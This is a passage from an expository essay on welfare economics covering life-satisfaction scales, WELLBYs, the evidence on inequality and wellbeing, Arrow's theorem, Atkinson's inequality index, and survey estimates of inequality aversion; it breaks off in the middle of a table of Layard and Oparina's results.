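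The Ukrainian result is hard to dismiss, since the war is unlikely to have left people as well off as before. The American result rests on stronger assumptions. Prati and Senik apply an error they measured over two weeks to memories of five years before, and any mistake accumulates over half a century. They do report that the rise survives a memory error five times as large. But Easterlin had another explanation for why people rate their past so low. They may recall how little they earned and judge it by today's standards, without recalling how they felt. Prati and Senik accept that nobody has yet separated the two explanations, and think the truth probably lies between no change in satisfaction and a doubling. A government that made mean satisfaction its goal would therefore have weak evidence for comparing decades, and better evidence for comparing people who answer in the same year.

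People may still use the scale differently from one another. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* gives a reason to hope that their answers are comparable, which is that people who want to be understood will read the scale as they expect others to. This is plausible for neighbours, but less obvious for people with very different ideas of what life can offer. An orphan who has never known anything but a monastery, for example, might sincerely answer 9.

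### The WELLBY

Economists who accept the scale can use it to compare policies. Their unit is the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. A therapy programme that raises the satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for two years produces 200 WELLBYs. The rule would be to fund whatever produces the most WELLBYs within a fixed budget.

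This is utilitarianism with life satisfaction as the measure of wellbeing. Raising one person from 2 to 7 for a year counts the same as raising five people from 7 to 8, or fifty people by a tenth of a point. Someone who would rather help the person at 2 may think that the lower steps on the scale represent larger differences in wellbeing, which is a question about measurement that experiments like the one with the sliders can help answer. Or they may think that a gain of the same size matters more when it goes to someone worse off. This view is called prioritarianism, and research on scales cannot show whether it is right.

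Like person-weighted growth, the WELLBY gives extra weight to the poor when a government hands out money, because the marginal utility of income falls as income rises. That is the only source of the extra weight, so it disappears when officials measure the benefit directly in points of satisfaction.

Measuring the benefit of a life-saving policy in WELLBYs also requires knowing which level of satisfaction is exactly as good as no life at all. An extra year at a satisfaction of 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs if that level is 0, but only 5 if it is 2. Asking people how satisfied they are doesn't reveal this level.

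### Whether inequality makes people less satisfied

If living in an unequal society made people miserable, satisfaction surveys should show it, and a utilitarian would have another reason to reduce inequality besides the fact that the poor benefit more from each extra pound. Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett made this claim famous in *The Spirit Level*, which argued that unequal societies make people anxious about status and so damage their health and happiness. Nicolas Sommet, a social psychologist at the University of Lausanne, says in LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026) that he found the book "a formidable utilitarian argument" when he read it in 2014, though he then spent years collecting evidence against it.

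*Income inequality and subjective well-being* (Ngamaba, Panagioti and Armitage, 2017) pooled the results of 24 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of −0.01 between income inequality and wellbeing, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.06. The correlation was −0.06 in developed countries and 0.16 in developing ones. The positive correlation may be because people in a fast-changing economy see others getting rich and expect to get rich themselves. But only five of the studies were from developing countries, and the evidence was cross-sectional, so it could not show cause and effect.

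Sommet and Elliot (2022), in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, looked at changes over time within the same places. They criticized *The Spirit Level* for never comparing more than 50 countries or states at once, because a few unusual ones could then produce a pattern by chance. Their main sample had over 13,000 Americans in 279 counties between 2006 and 2016. When a county's Gini coefficient rose, its residents' happiness did not change significantly. Because a small study can easily miss a real effect, they also tested whether the effect was smaller than a correlation of 0.05, which researchers usually regard as trivial. It was, in this sample and in three smaller ones that followed the same people for four years. For states, the result from one of the smaller samples was inconclusive. A more serious limitation is that the Gini coefficient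 within a county typically varied by only about 0.01, so the results are little evidence of what a large change in inequality would do.

In November 2025 *Nature* published the largest meta-analysis so far, *No meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, by Sommet, Adrien Fillon, Ocyna Rudmann, Alfredo Rossi Saldanha Cunha and Annahita Ehsan. They combined 168 studies with 11,389,871 participants in 38,335 geographical units. The three earlier meta-analyses had 24, 12 and 9 studies. They also asked researchers for unpublished results. Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* reprints the abstract with the main figures. For wellbeing, the standardised odds ratio was 0.979, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.951 to 1.008. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, and the estimate was closer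 to 1 than the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful.

After Sommet and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the link between inequality and mental health was also equivalent to no association, with an odds ratio of 1.019 (0.990 to 1.049). Small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking, and before the correction, mental health looked worse in more unequal places. About 95% of 768 alternative ways of running the analysis supported the conclusions.

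These averages combine samples with different results. In low-income samples, more inequality was associated with worse mental health. It was also associated with lower wellbeing where inflation was high, and with higher wellbeing where inflation was low. Both patterns appeared again in the Gallup World Poll, with up to 2 million respondents. Sommet and colleagues conclude that inequality amplifies other troubles, such as poverty and rising prices, but is not a root cause of unhappiness. This fits the data, but they found the inflation pattern by searching hundreds of national indicators, so that pattern is weaker evidence than the main result.

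They also rated 80% of the studies as at high risk of bias. If most of the studies measured inequality badly, the pooled average could be too close to zero. However, a summary quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026) reports that the average for wellbeing did not depend on the quality or design of the studies. A formal grading of the evidence also rated the null results as more certain than the negative ones. So we have good reason to stop treating the harm as an established fact, but weaker reason to think that a large change in inequality would not affect satisfaction.

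Other reviews seem less favourable to the null result. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* reviewed 42 studies of areas within countries and found that 23 at least partly supported the view that inequality does harm. But counting studies gives small ones as much weight as large ones, and doesn't correct for unpublished studies that found no effect. *Mind the gap* (2025), with data from 71 countries, found that perceived inequality predicts people's wellbeing better than measured inequality does. This may be because people react to the inequality they notice, or because unhappy people notice more of it.

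Taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor could still do good. Suppose everyone has an income of 40,000, and then half the population drops to 20,000 while the other half rises to 60,000. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.25. If each doubling of income is worth 0.3 points, the poorer half loses 0.3 and the richer half gains about 0.18, so mean satisfaction falls by 0.06. A survey could easily miss a change that small, even though the poorer half loses five times as much. Sommet says that poverty has disastrous effects on wellbeing, and would aim redistribution at lifting people out of it rather than at narrowing the gap. Doing this with money from the rich would also narrow the gap.

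The evidence weakens the claim that inequality is bad because living with it makes people feel worse. For a utilitarian who measures wellbeing by life satisfaction, that removes much of the case against inequality itself, but leaves the case for helping people who have little. Other objections to concentrated wealth do not depend on this claim. Someone who thinks it unjust that a few people own so much, or who worries about the power it gives them, could still object in a country where everyone rated their satisfaction at 8. Sommet and Elliot say that their results do not make income inequality acceptable, and that moral arguments against it remain. In the developing countries where satisfaction was higher when incomes were more unequal, people may have been hopeful about getting rich themselves, but their hope doesn't show that the distribution was fair.

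## Social welfare functions: turning many lives into one ranking

Anyone who adds up satisfaction across a population assumes that we can compare one person's gain with another's. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins denied that science could make such comparisons. He was attacking an argument for redistribution that most English economists then accepted, which was that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, provided production doesn't suffer much, because the marginal utility of income falls as income rises.

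Robbins accepted falling marginal utility as a claim about one person. If two observers disagree about whether Ana prefers bread to wine, they can ask her or watch her shop. But these methods can't settle whether an extra pound gives more satisfaction to Ana, who has £1,000, or to Ben, who has £2,000. Ana and Ben may each claim to gain more, and a blood test would not measure their satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste does. Robbins thought we could call this claim hateful but could not refute it.

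Robbins still thought people could defend redistribution, either by appeal to "ultimate standards of value" or on the grounds that it is convenient to treat everyone as equally capable of satisfaction. But being told that his neighbour really was his equal in this respect filled him with "unutterable fury". He also thought that showing a market satisfies demand as fully as possible does not show that the result is desirable, so his argument gives no support to leaving the distribution of income as it is.

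Robbins's standard of proof seems too high. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. We may not be able to prove the visitor wrong about his caste, but people of both castes flinch at the same injuries and go hungry in the same way, which is evidence against him. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* makes a commonsense case for such comparisons but finds that most economists still side with Robbins.

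### Writing the judgement down

Abram Bergson in 1938, and Paul Samuelson after him, proposed to keep the moral judgement and state it openly. Their social welfare function has the form

W = W(u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ)

where each u is one person's wellbeing and a higher W means a better state of society. Someone has to supply the function, whether a voter, a minister or a philosopher. The economist then works out which policies it favours, and doesn't have to claim that the function is scientifically correct.

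Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, credits Bergson and Samuelson with the main reason for using a social welfare function. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must be ranking distributions of individual situations, and a social welfare function is a way of writing down that ranking. An approach that does not fit this form must sometimes imply that an improvement in somebody's situation is bad for society. The argument is powerful, but it requires a suitable measure of each person's situation, and finding one may take most of the effort.

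The same form can also express very different moral views. Fleurbaey shows how a libertarian could use it, by measuring each person's position as their income after tax divided by their income before tax. A billionaire who pays 40% in tax then scores 0.6 and a cleaner who pays 10% scores 0.9, so the billionaire counts as worse off and has the stronger claim to help. Whether a social welfare function favours redistribution therefore depends on what u measures and how W combines the u's.

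### Arrow's theorem

A democrat might hope to derive society's ranking from people's preferences instead of choosing a function. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose among three ways to share 100, and each wants as much as possible.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Plan Y | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Plan Z | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Ana and Cleo prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cleo prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Sen notes that such cycles are especially common when people are dividing something and each cares only about their own share.

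In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out what he required of it:

- The rule has to work whatever people happen to prefer.
- It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, society must rank X above Y.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
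- Society's ranking of X and Y may depend only on how people rank X against Y, and not on what they think of Z.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all these conditions.

The proof works by shrinking the group that gets its way. A group is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everybody else wants. Everyone together is decisive, because society must respect unanimous preferences. Suppose we split any decisive group into two parts. The people in one part rank the plans X, Y, Z, those in the other part Y, Z, X, and everybody outside the group Z, X, Y. The whole group prefers Y to Z, so society ranks Y above Z. If society also ranks Y above X, the part that ranked Y first has got its way against everybody else. If it doesn't, society ranks X at least as high as Y, and therefore above Z, which only the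 part that ranked X first wanted. Either way, one part has got its way alone on a pair of options. Society's ranking of that pair can't depend on the third option, so the same part would get its way on the pair whatever people thought of the rest, and a further step extends this to every pair. That part is therefore decisive by itself, and we can keep splitting until one person is left, who is a dictator.

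Defenders of Bergson and Samuelson replied that the theorem did not apply to their approach, which needed a ranking only for the tastes people actually have, not a rule for all possible tastes. Ian Little wrote in 1952 that if tastes changed, there would be a new ranking, which need not be related to the old one. This avoids the theorem by dropping the requirement that society's ranking of two options stay the same when only opinions about other options change. It still leaves open how to weigh Ana's loss against Ben's gain.

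### What rankings leave out

Sen traced the impossibility to Arrow's restrictions on the information a rule could use. Arrow agreed with Robbins that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", so his rules could use only each person's ranking of the options. Suppose a tax would take 10 from Ana and give it to Ben. Ana is against it and Ben is for it, whether Ana is a landlord and Ben a beggar or the other way round. Sen points out that Arrow's conditions together also prevent the rule from looking at their incomes directly. Only the preferences for and against each option can count, so the rule cannot give priority to whoever is poorer. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen, avoiding comparisons between people makes it impossible to reach any interesting conclusions about inequality.

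Sen then found that adding information about how strong each person's preferences are does not help if we still can't compare people. We might know that Ana's loss from the tax is half as bad for her as losing her job. But we can't conclude whether her loss is larger than Ben's gain, because Ana's numbers would describe her preferences equally well if we multiplied them all by 1,000. Knowing who is worse off than whom does help, even if we can't say by how much. We can then rank states by the position of the worst-off person, which is consistent and involves no dictator.

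Comparisons of wellbeing between people do not have to be complete or exact. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the total loss of all the other Romans. We can say this without being able to place everyone's wellbeing on one precise scale.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use grades. Suppose people rate each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and society ranks the options by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, with an odd number of people, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in life. But the rule works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their thresholds for each grade can differ widely, grades contain no more usable information than rankings do, and a theorem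 closely related to Arrow's applies.

### The sum, the curved sum and the worst off

If we can compare people fully, the simplest function is the utilitarian sum:

W = u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ

A prioritarian first transforms each person's wellbeing:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + ... + g(uₙ)

Here g rises with wellbeing but gets flatter, so a gain of the same size adds less to W when it goes to someone who is already well off. Mathematicians call such a function concave. A common choice is g(u) = u^(1−α)/(1−α), or the logarithm of u when α = 1, where α is inequality aversion applied to wellbeing. At α = 0 the function is utilitarian again. As α grows, the worst-off person counts for more and more, and in the limit the ranking depends on that person alone:

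W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ

Economists call this last rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, although Rawls himself compared people's resources and not their wellbeing.

Suppose a government has 100 units of money to divide between Ana and Ben. Ana's wellbeing is the square root of the amount she receives. Ben has a disability, and he gets half as much wellbeing as Ana would from the same amount. Each rule leads to a different division.

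| Rule | Money to Ana | Money to Ben | Ana's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Largest sum of logarithms (α = 1) | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Best for the worst off | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian rule gives Ben less money because he is disabled, which Sen regards as a serious fault in the theory. The third rule makes Ana and Ben equally well off, but it would take almost everything from Ana if Ben's disability were severe enough, however little good the money did him. The prioritarian result depends on α, and the example doesn't show which α is right.

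A prioritarian also needs a scale with a fixed zero. Suppose one policy gives two people wellbeing of 2 and 8, and another gives them 4 and 5. The sum of logarithms, which ranks policies in the same order as the product, favours the second policy (20 against 16). If we add 10 to every score, which only moves the zero, the first policy wins (216 against 210), although nobody's life has changed. The utilitarian ranking and the ranking by the worst off stay the same. This is one way to understand the objection in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) that even when we can compare both levels and gains, every usable rule has to ignore a range of facts about distribution. Sen's way out of Arrow's theorem works, but it allows only a few rules unless we can measure wellbeing very well.

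### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi argued that rational people should measure social welfare by adding up individual utilities. He assumed that each person judges gambles by their expected utility (the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) and that society should do the same. He also assumed that society should be indifferent between two gambles if every individual is. From these assumptions he proved that W must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights are equal if society treats people impartially.

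One problem for prioritarians is that they can reject a policy that everyone affected prefers. Suppose a safe policy gives Ana and Ben a wellbeing of 4 each, while under a risky policy one coin toss decides whether both get 9 or both get 0. Each expects 4.5 from the risky policy, so if they judge gambles by expected wellbeing, both prefer it. But a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of their wellbeing values the safe policy at 2 + 2 = 4 and the risky one at the average of 6 and 0, which is 3, so she chooses the safe policy. She can't defend this choice by pointing to inequality, because Ana and Ben end up equal whichever way the coin falls.

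Harsanyi also asked which society you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it. He thought a rational person would choose the one with the highest average wellbeing, which for a fixed population is also the one with the highest total.

Prioritarians can reply that the moral importance of a gain depends on how people's lives actually turn out. Someone who ends up at 0 is badly off even if the gamble was in their interest beforehand. A prioritarian who doesn't want to overrule Ana and Ben can instead transform each person's expected wellbeing, and then she accepts the risky policy. But in other cases she will choose a gamble whose result she would judge worse than the alternative whichever way the coin fell.

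Critics of Harsanyi also question what he was adding up. His utilities are numbers that represent choices between gambles. If Ana is cautious and prefers a certain wellbeing of 4 to an even chance of 9 or 0, then her utility must rise less steeply than her wellbeing, and might be its square root. Adding up such utilities gives the sum of square roots that the prioritarian wanted. The critics seem right that the theorem alone cannot establish utilitarianism about wellbeing. But the coin toss still shows that prioritarians must either sometimes overrule everybody's expectations or give up a plausible rule about choosing under risk.

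There is also a moral objection to imagining that you could be anyone. If I accept a risk for a larger benefit, I may lose, but I also had a chance of winning. When a government makes Ben poorer so that Ana gains more than he loses, Ben gets nothing in return.

### Atkinson's measure

Governments have much better data on income than on wellbeing, so in 1970 Anthony Atkinson applied the same kind of curved function to income. The idea that a measure of inequality should come from an explicit rule for adding people up dates back to Hugh Dalton in 1920, according to *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026).

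Suppose the value of a distribution is the average of φ(y), where y is a person's income and φ rises but gets flatter. Suppose also that multiplying all incomes by the same number never changes which of two distributions is better. Then the value of an extra pound for Ana, compared with an extra pound for Ben, can depend only on the ratio of their incomes. This means that an extra pound has a value proportional to 1/y^ε, where ε is inequality aversion applied to income. Adding up the value of each successive pound gives

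φ(y) = y^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or the logarithm of y when ε = 1.

Atkinson then asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. This equally distributed equivalent, e, has to satisfy

φ(e) = the average of φ(y₁), φ(y₂), ..., φ(yₙ).

The factor 1/(1−ε) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

e = [(y₁^(1−ε) + y₂^(1−ε) + ... + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)).

When ε = 1, e is the geometric mean. Atkinson's index of inequality is the share of income that a society could give up without loss if it divided the rest equally:

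I = 1 − e/μ

where μ is mean income. Rearranged, this becomes e = μ(1 − I), so e is mean income with a deduction for inequality.

Two societies have three people each. Their incomes are 10, 40 and 100 in society A, and 25, 30 and 35 in society B. Society A has a higher total income, 150 compared with 90, but its poorest member has much less than B's.

| ε | Equivalent income in A | Index in A | Equivalent income in B | Index in B |
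|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 34.2 | 0.32 | 29.7 | 0.01 |
| 1.3 | 29.8 | 0.40 | 29.6 | 0.01 |
| 1.4 | 28.5 | 0.43 | 29.6 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 0.56 | 29.4 | 0.02 |
| No upper limit | 10 | 0.80 | 25 | 0.17 |

At ε = 0 the equivalent income is the mean, so ranking countries by average income amounts to choosing an inequality aversion of zero. Society A is still clearly ahead at ε = 1, as it would be under person-weighted growth based on logarithms. The ranking reverses at about ε = 1.32.

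Published estimates of ε differ by at least 0.1, the gap between 1.3 and 1.4. At 1.3, an extra unit of income for the person with 10 counts 20 times as much as one for the person with 100, and at 1.4 it counts 25 times as much. Hardly anyone has moral opinions precise enough to choose between 20 and 25. When two societies are this close, it is more honest to report the value of ε at which their ranking reverses than to rank one above the other.

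### One formula, two meanings

A utilitarian can use Atkinson's formula without caring about inequality in itself. For her, ε only describes how fast the marginal utility of income falls, which is a question of fact. A prioritarian can use the same formula to express the moral judgement that benefits to the worse off matter more.

The two ideas can also combine. Suppose wellbeing is u = y^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures how fast the marginal utility of income falls. A prioritarian then raises u to the power 1−α. The result is income raised to the power (1−η)(1−α), so

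1 − ε = (1 − η)(1 − α).

The prioritarian version requires positive wellbeing, so η must be below 1, but a utilitarian (α = 0) can use any η. A utilitarian who thinks that marginal utility falls quickly (η = 1.4) could have an ε of 1.4. So could someone who thinks wellbeing rises in proportion to income (η = 0) but has a moral inequality aversion of α = 1.4, or someone who holds that η = 0.5 and α = 1.8. All three rank every pair of income distributions identically, and they all prefer society B to society A.

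The three would respond differently to new evidence. If each doubling of income adds about the same satisfaction, and satisfaction is a good measure of wellbeing, then η is about 1. A utilitarian who accepts this has to prefer society A, which scores 34.2 to B's 29.7. If she still thinks B is better, she must either question the data or give up utilitarianism. They would also disagree about policies that don't involve money. If two patients would gain the same wellbeing from a treatment that only one can have, a utilitarian is indifferent, whereas a prioritarian chooses the patient who is worse off.

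### Aversion to unequal chances

Atkinson's formula gives the same value to a society in which the children of rich parents get all the good jobs and one in which everybody has the same chance of getting them, if the final incomes are the same. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, propose a function that distinguishes the two. They divide people into groups according to circumstances they did not choose, such as their parents' income. They work out the average utility U in each group, and then combine the groups:

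V = −(1/θ) × ln[q₁e^(−θU₁) + q₂e^(−θU₂) + ...]

Each q is a group's share of the population, e is the base of natural logarithms, and θ measures aversion to unequal opportunity. V approaches the utilitarian average as θ approaches 0, and comes to depend only on the group with the worst prospects as θ grows without limit.

In one of their examples, 20% of people have rich parents and 80% have poor parents, and everyone earns either $1 or $2. Of those with rich parents, 90% earn $2, compared with 40% of those with poor parents. If utility is the logarithm of income, this society is as good as one where everyone has $1.41 for certain when θ is 0, and $1.39 when θ is 2. The figure falls to $1.32 as θ grows without limit. If both groups had a 50% chance of earning $2, it would be $1.41 for every θ. Only unequal opportunity lowers the figure, since half the population earns $2 in both cases.

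Wienand and colleagues prove that the logarithm follows from their assumptions about aversion to unequal opportunity, together with the requirements that more income is better and that multiplying all incomes by the same number does not change the ranking. If each person were their own group, the ranking would match Atkinson's with ε = 1 + θ. The 1 comes from the falling marginal utility of income, and the θ comes from the moral judgement.

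They applied the function to American family incomes. For people born in the 1940s, a 10% difference in parents' income went with a difference of about 2% in their own income. For those born in the 1980s, it was about 4.4%. The 1940s generation ranks highest and the 1980s generation lowest for every value of θ, but the order of the three generations in between depends on θ. Adjusting for smaller households makes these rankings less clear. The rankings also use only labour income, so they omit capital income, which grew particularly strongly over the period.

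Comparisons between places are less stable. Among the 50 largest American commuting zones, Bridgeport ranks 7th and Los Angeles 39th when θ is 0, but Los Angeles overtakes Bridgeport when θ is high enough. If θ can take any value from 0 to 2, only Boston, Jacksonville and New Orleans keep a fixed rank, and if θ has no upper limit, none of the 50 zones does.

The groups' names also have no effect on V. Suppose half of all children have rich parents and half have poor parents. If the two halves swapped prospects, so that the children of the poor had the better chances, V would not change. Wienand and colleagues accept this because they are evaluating individual opportunities, not the fortunes of families. Someone who objects to great wealth because the same families keep it for generations would need a different function.

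### Aversion that changes with circumstances

In all these functions, a parameter such as ε stays fixed however rich or poor the society is. Echenique and colleagues let it vary, and they introduce the idea with medical triage. Doctors normally treat the sickest patients first, but under many disaster guidelines they should instead save as many lives as possible. During Hurricane Katrina, for example, staff at a New Orleans hospital without power first evacuated the patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last.

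It is hard to write a consistent rule that maximises average welfare in a crisis and otherwise helps the worst off. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, which would double either of two patients' chances of survival. Without it, a frail patient has a 10% chance and a stronger patient has 50%. If the stronger patient gets it, the chances are 10% and 100%, an average of 55%. If the frail patient gets it, they are 20% and 50%. The hospital counts welfare below 40% as a crisis. If it maximises the average, welfare is that average, 55%, so there was no crisis and it should have helped the frail patient. If it helps the frail patient, welfare is the worst-off patient's chance, 20%, so there was a crisis and it should have maximised the average.

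Echenique and colleagues avoid this by making the weight on the worst off rise smoothly with welfare, and by requiring that the welfare level which sets the weight is the same as the one that results. In their simplest version, welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

and solving for v gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest). For the two patients, this is about 0.38 if the stronger one gets the ventilator and 0.30 if the frail one does, so the stronger patient gets it. In a larger population with enough ventilators for half the patients, the frail have priority as long as they make up less than about 19% of the total. Above that share, the stronger patients come first.

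The opposite pattern may be more plausible for income. A society of two people with $50,000 each may seem better off than one with incomes of $25,000 and $95,000, because it is worth giving up $20,000 in total to keep someone out of poverty. If all incomes double, the choice is between $100,000 each and incomes of $50,000 and $190,000. Nobody is poor any more, and some people would now prefer the larger total. Atkinson's formula can't represent this change in preference, since it requires the ranking to stay the same when all incomes double. Echenique and colleagues also describe functions that can represent it, in which aversion to inequality rises as society gets poorer.

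These functions can represent views that a fixed ε excludes, but a change in practice is only weak evidence that people hold such views. A doctor who always wanted to save as many lives as possible might treat the sickest first on a quiet day, because the others could safely wait, and then reverse the order in a flood. Governments have also both raised and lowered the priority they give to the worst off. The American relief law of 2021 protected schools in poor areas from the deepest cuts, but American budget cuts after the 2008 recession gave the worst-off students lower priority.

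## Finding out how much inequality people would accept

Anyone using a social welfare function has to choose a number for inequality aversion, and moral argument has not produced one that everybody accepts. Some economists have therefore asked the public, and others have tried to infer one from existing taxes. Their results range from hardly any aversion to a great deal, and much of the difference comes from how they ask.

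### Transfers that lose money on the way

In a thought experiment that the economist Arthur Okun made famous in 1975, money is carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and some is lost on the way. Respondents say how large a leak they would accept. Suppose Ben has twice Ana's income. In Atkinson's formula, an extra pound then counts 2^ε times as much for Ana as for Ben. Someone who would take a small sum from Ben as long as at least 71% of it reached Ana has an ε of 0.5, because 1/2^0.5 is 0.71. A minimum of 93% implies an ε of 0.1, and a minimum of 50% implies an ε of 1. Layard and Oparina (2026) report in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that estimates from such questions are usually between 0.1 and 0.5.

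This arithmetic works only for small sums. If Ana has 20,000 and Ben has 40,000, moving 20,000 from Ben to Ana without a leak just swaps their incomes, so with any leak even someone with an ε of 3 should refuse. A researcher would be wrong to treat that refusal as a sign of low inequality aversion.

In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) showed nearly 4,000 Americans pairs of people with different after-tax incomes, from $8,000 to $500,000 a year. In the main version, each person in a pair had received $1,500, and the participant chose between two ways of changing these payments. One option always moved $500 from the richer person to the poorer one. The other might take $1,375 from the richer person and give the poorer one $625. Compared with the first option, this takes another $875 from the richer person and gives the poorer one another $125, so a participant who finds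 the two equally good values a dollar for the richer person one-seventh as much as a dollar for the poorer one. The study used real money, and the researchers promised to carry out one choice made by one randomly selected participant.

The average ε was 0.34, so a dollar for someone with twice the income counts as 79 cents. About 65% of participants gave more weight to poorer people. The others gave more weight to richer people, and Capozza and Srinivasan suggest that some of them wanted to undo redistribution already made through taxes.

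The estimate ranged from 0.07 to 0.76 across the eight versions of the experiment. It was 0.76 when the choices were hypothetical and 0.53 in the matching version with real money. It was also higher when both people gained something than when the participant had to take money from one of them (0.51 against 0.37). The final payments were the same in both cases, so people seem reluctant to impose a loss, even on someone rich.

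*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) argues that the leaky bucket gives low estimates because part of the money visibly goes to waste. It proposes asking how much one person may be made to lose so that another can gain a lot. Suppose Ana and Ben both have incomes of 40,000 and Ben's possible gain has no limit. With an ε of 2, Atkinson's formula never allows Ana to lose more than half her income, and with an ε of 3 the limit is 29%. But if ε is 1 or less, a large enough gain for Ben can justify taking almost everything she has. Many people would presumably find that outrageous, including some who would refuse a bucket that loses a third of the money. Those people's answers would imply an ε above 1 on the new question and below 0.6 on the leaky bucket.

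### Choosing a whole society

Researchers can also describe two societies, one richer on average but more unequal, and ask people which is better. Layard and Oparina report that estimates from such comparisons range from 1 to over 3.

Costa-Font and Cowell (2025), in *Specific egalitarianism?*, asked people in England to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild, without knowing whether the grandchild would be rich or poor there. About 2,000 people took part in 2016 and a similar number in 2017. In one society, incomes ranged from £20,000 to £100,000, with an average of £60,000. In an alternative, they ranged from £30,000 to £70,000, with an average of £50,000. If incomes are evenly spread within each range, the second society has 40% less inequality, measured as the standard deviation of incomes divided by their mean.

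Costa-Font and Cowell then calculated what percentage of income each person would give up to reduce this measure by 1%. The average was 1.50 in 2016 and 0.84 in 2017, when a second question narrowed down each person's answer. These numbers are not comparable to estimates of ε because they are on a different scale. Someone who finds the two societies above equally good scores 0.36 on Costa-Font and Cowell's scale but has an ε of about 2.7 in Atkinson's formula.

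The averages also describe few of the participants. The most common answers were at the two extremes, strongly for either the more equal society or the more unequal one. In 2017, about 10% of participants gave contradictory answers to the first and second questions. When the researchers asked people in 2016 how far they agreed that reducing inequality matters more than raising the total, the answers clustered in the middle instead, averaging 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

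### Gambles behind a veil

Choosing a society for a grandchild is partly a gamble, so a cautious person might pick the more equal one without caring about equality. Harsanyi thought that a rational, impartial person would choose between societies the same way they choose between personal gambles. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) compared the two by giving 300 British adults both kinds of choice.

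The participants read about five people, from one who loves their job, family and sports to one who is too ill to work and always lonely. They typically guessed that these people would rate their lives at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Each participant then acted as a policymaker and chose between two policies. For example, one policy would put everyone at 6, while the other would raise some people to 8 but drop others to 4. The policy would also affect the participant, who did not know whether they would gain or lose. The share of people who would lose started at one half and fell in steps until the participant accepted the unequal policy, if necessary to one in a million. If the largest share a participant accepts is one in five, four people gain for each one who loses, so for that participant a loss counts four times as much as a gain of the same size.

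The median for society was also four when choices involving death were left out. When participants made similar choices about a medical treatment for themselves, the median was only 2.2. About 87% were averse to inequality in society and 79% to risk in their own lives, and neither attitude was related to their politics. Cooper and colleagues also calculated the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution, which has a mean of 7.45. This level was 5.69 using the median participant's judgements about society and 6.53 using the average.

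Part of this deduction may arise because most of us treat a one-in-a-million chance as if it were much larger. Depending on the method, the deduction from the British mean was between 0.46 and 1.76 points. A typical correction for this habit reduces it to between 0.30 and 0.74 points, but the correction is a guess, because nobody has measured the habit for chances below one in a hundred.

People who avoided risk for themselves also tended to avoid inequality in society (the correlation was 0.62). But *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) found that the two attitudes were independent in experiments where people made choices about society and about investments with the same possible results for themselves. Either way, choices behind a veil do not measure only caution about one's own risks. The rest is not necessarily a belief in equality. Many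 people would be more careful when imposing a risk on others, as a policymaker does, than when consenting to one themselves, as a patient does before a risky operation.

### Rating gains directly

Layard and Oparina asked people directly for the weights. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov put their questions to a representative sample of 2,068 British adults. Respondents first rated their own satisfaction with life and read how others in the country had answered. They then judged how valuable it is to raise someone's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. As a guide, Layard and Oparina set the value of going from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents used a dial to give each higher step a value between 0 and 100. The steps started at 2 because only about 1% of people in Britain report anything lower.

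| Step in life satisfaction | Median value |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) |
| 3 to 4 | 83 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 |
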